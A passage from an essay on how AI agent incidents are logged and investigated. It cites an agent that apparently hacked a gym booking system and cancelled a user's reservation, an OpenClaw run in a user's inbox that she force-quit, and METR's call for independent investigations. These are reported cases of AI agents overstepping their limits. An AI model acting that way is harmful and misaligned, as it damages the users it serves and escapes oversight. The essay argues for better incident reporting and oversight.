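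Repeated small accidents may also make people take them less seriously. "It's not the end of the world," Andrew told the ABC. A good report would therefore record the damage done, which safeguard failed, and what the same failure could do elsewhere. Losing a place in a gym class is trivial, but the same missing check in a hospital's booking system could lead to a cancelled operation.

Public databases already collect such cases, with mixed results. The AI Incident Database created its entry on Yue's inbox, *Incident 1542* (2026), 115 days after the event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had an entry on the gym case the day the story broke, with an AI-generated summary. The title of that entry, *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), names the model but not OpenClaw, while the title of the inbox entry names OpenClaw but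 no model. To learn whether a fault lies in the scaffold, someone would need to know the model and the scaffold, the version of each, the agent's permissions and its exact instructions.

METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, wants investigators to have as much access and independence as America's air-accident board, and would consider making this compulsory for serious incidents.

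A law could require that of OpenAI, but it would be hard to enforce against the anonymous owner of MJ Rathbun. For hobbyists, reporting has to be easy and voluntary. When a user force-quits a run, as Yue did, OpenClaw could offer to send a report with the model, settings and recent commands already filled in and private text removed.
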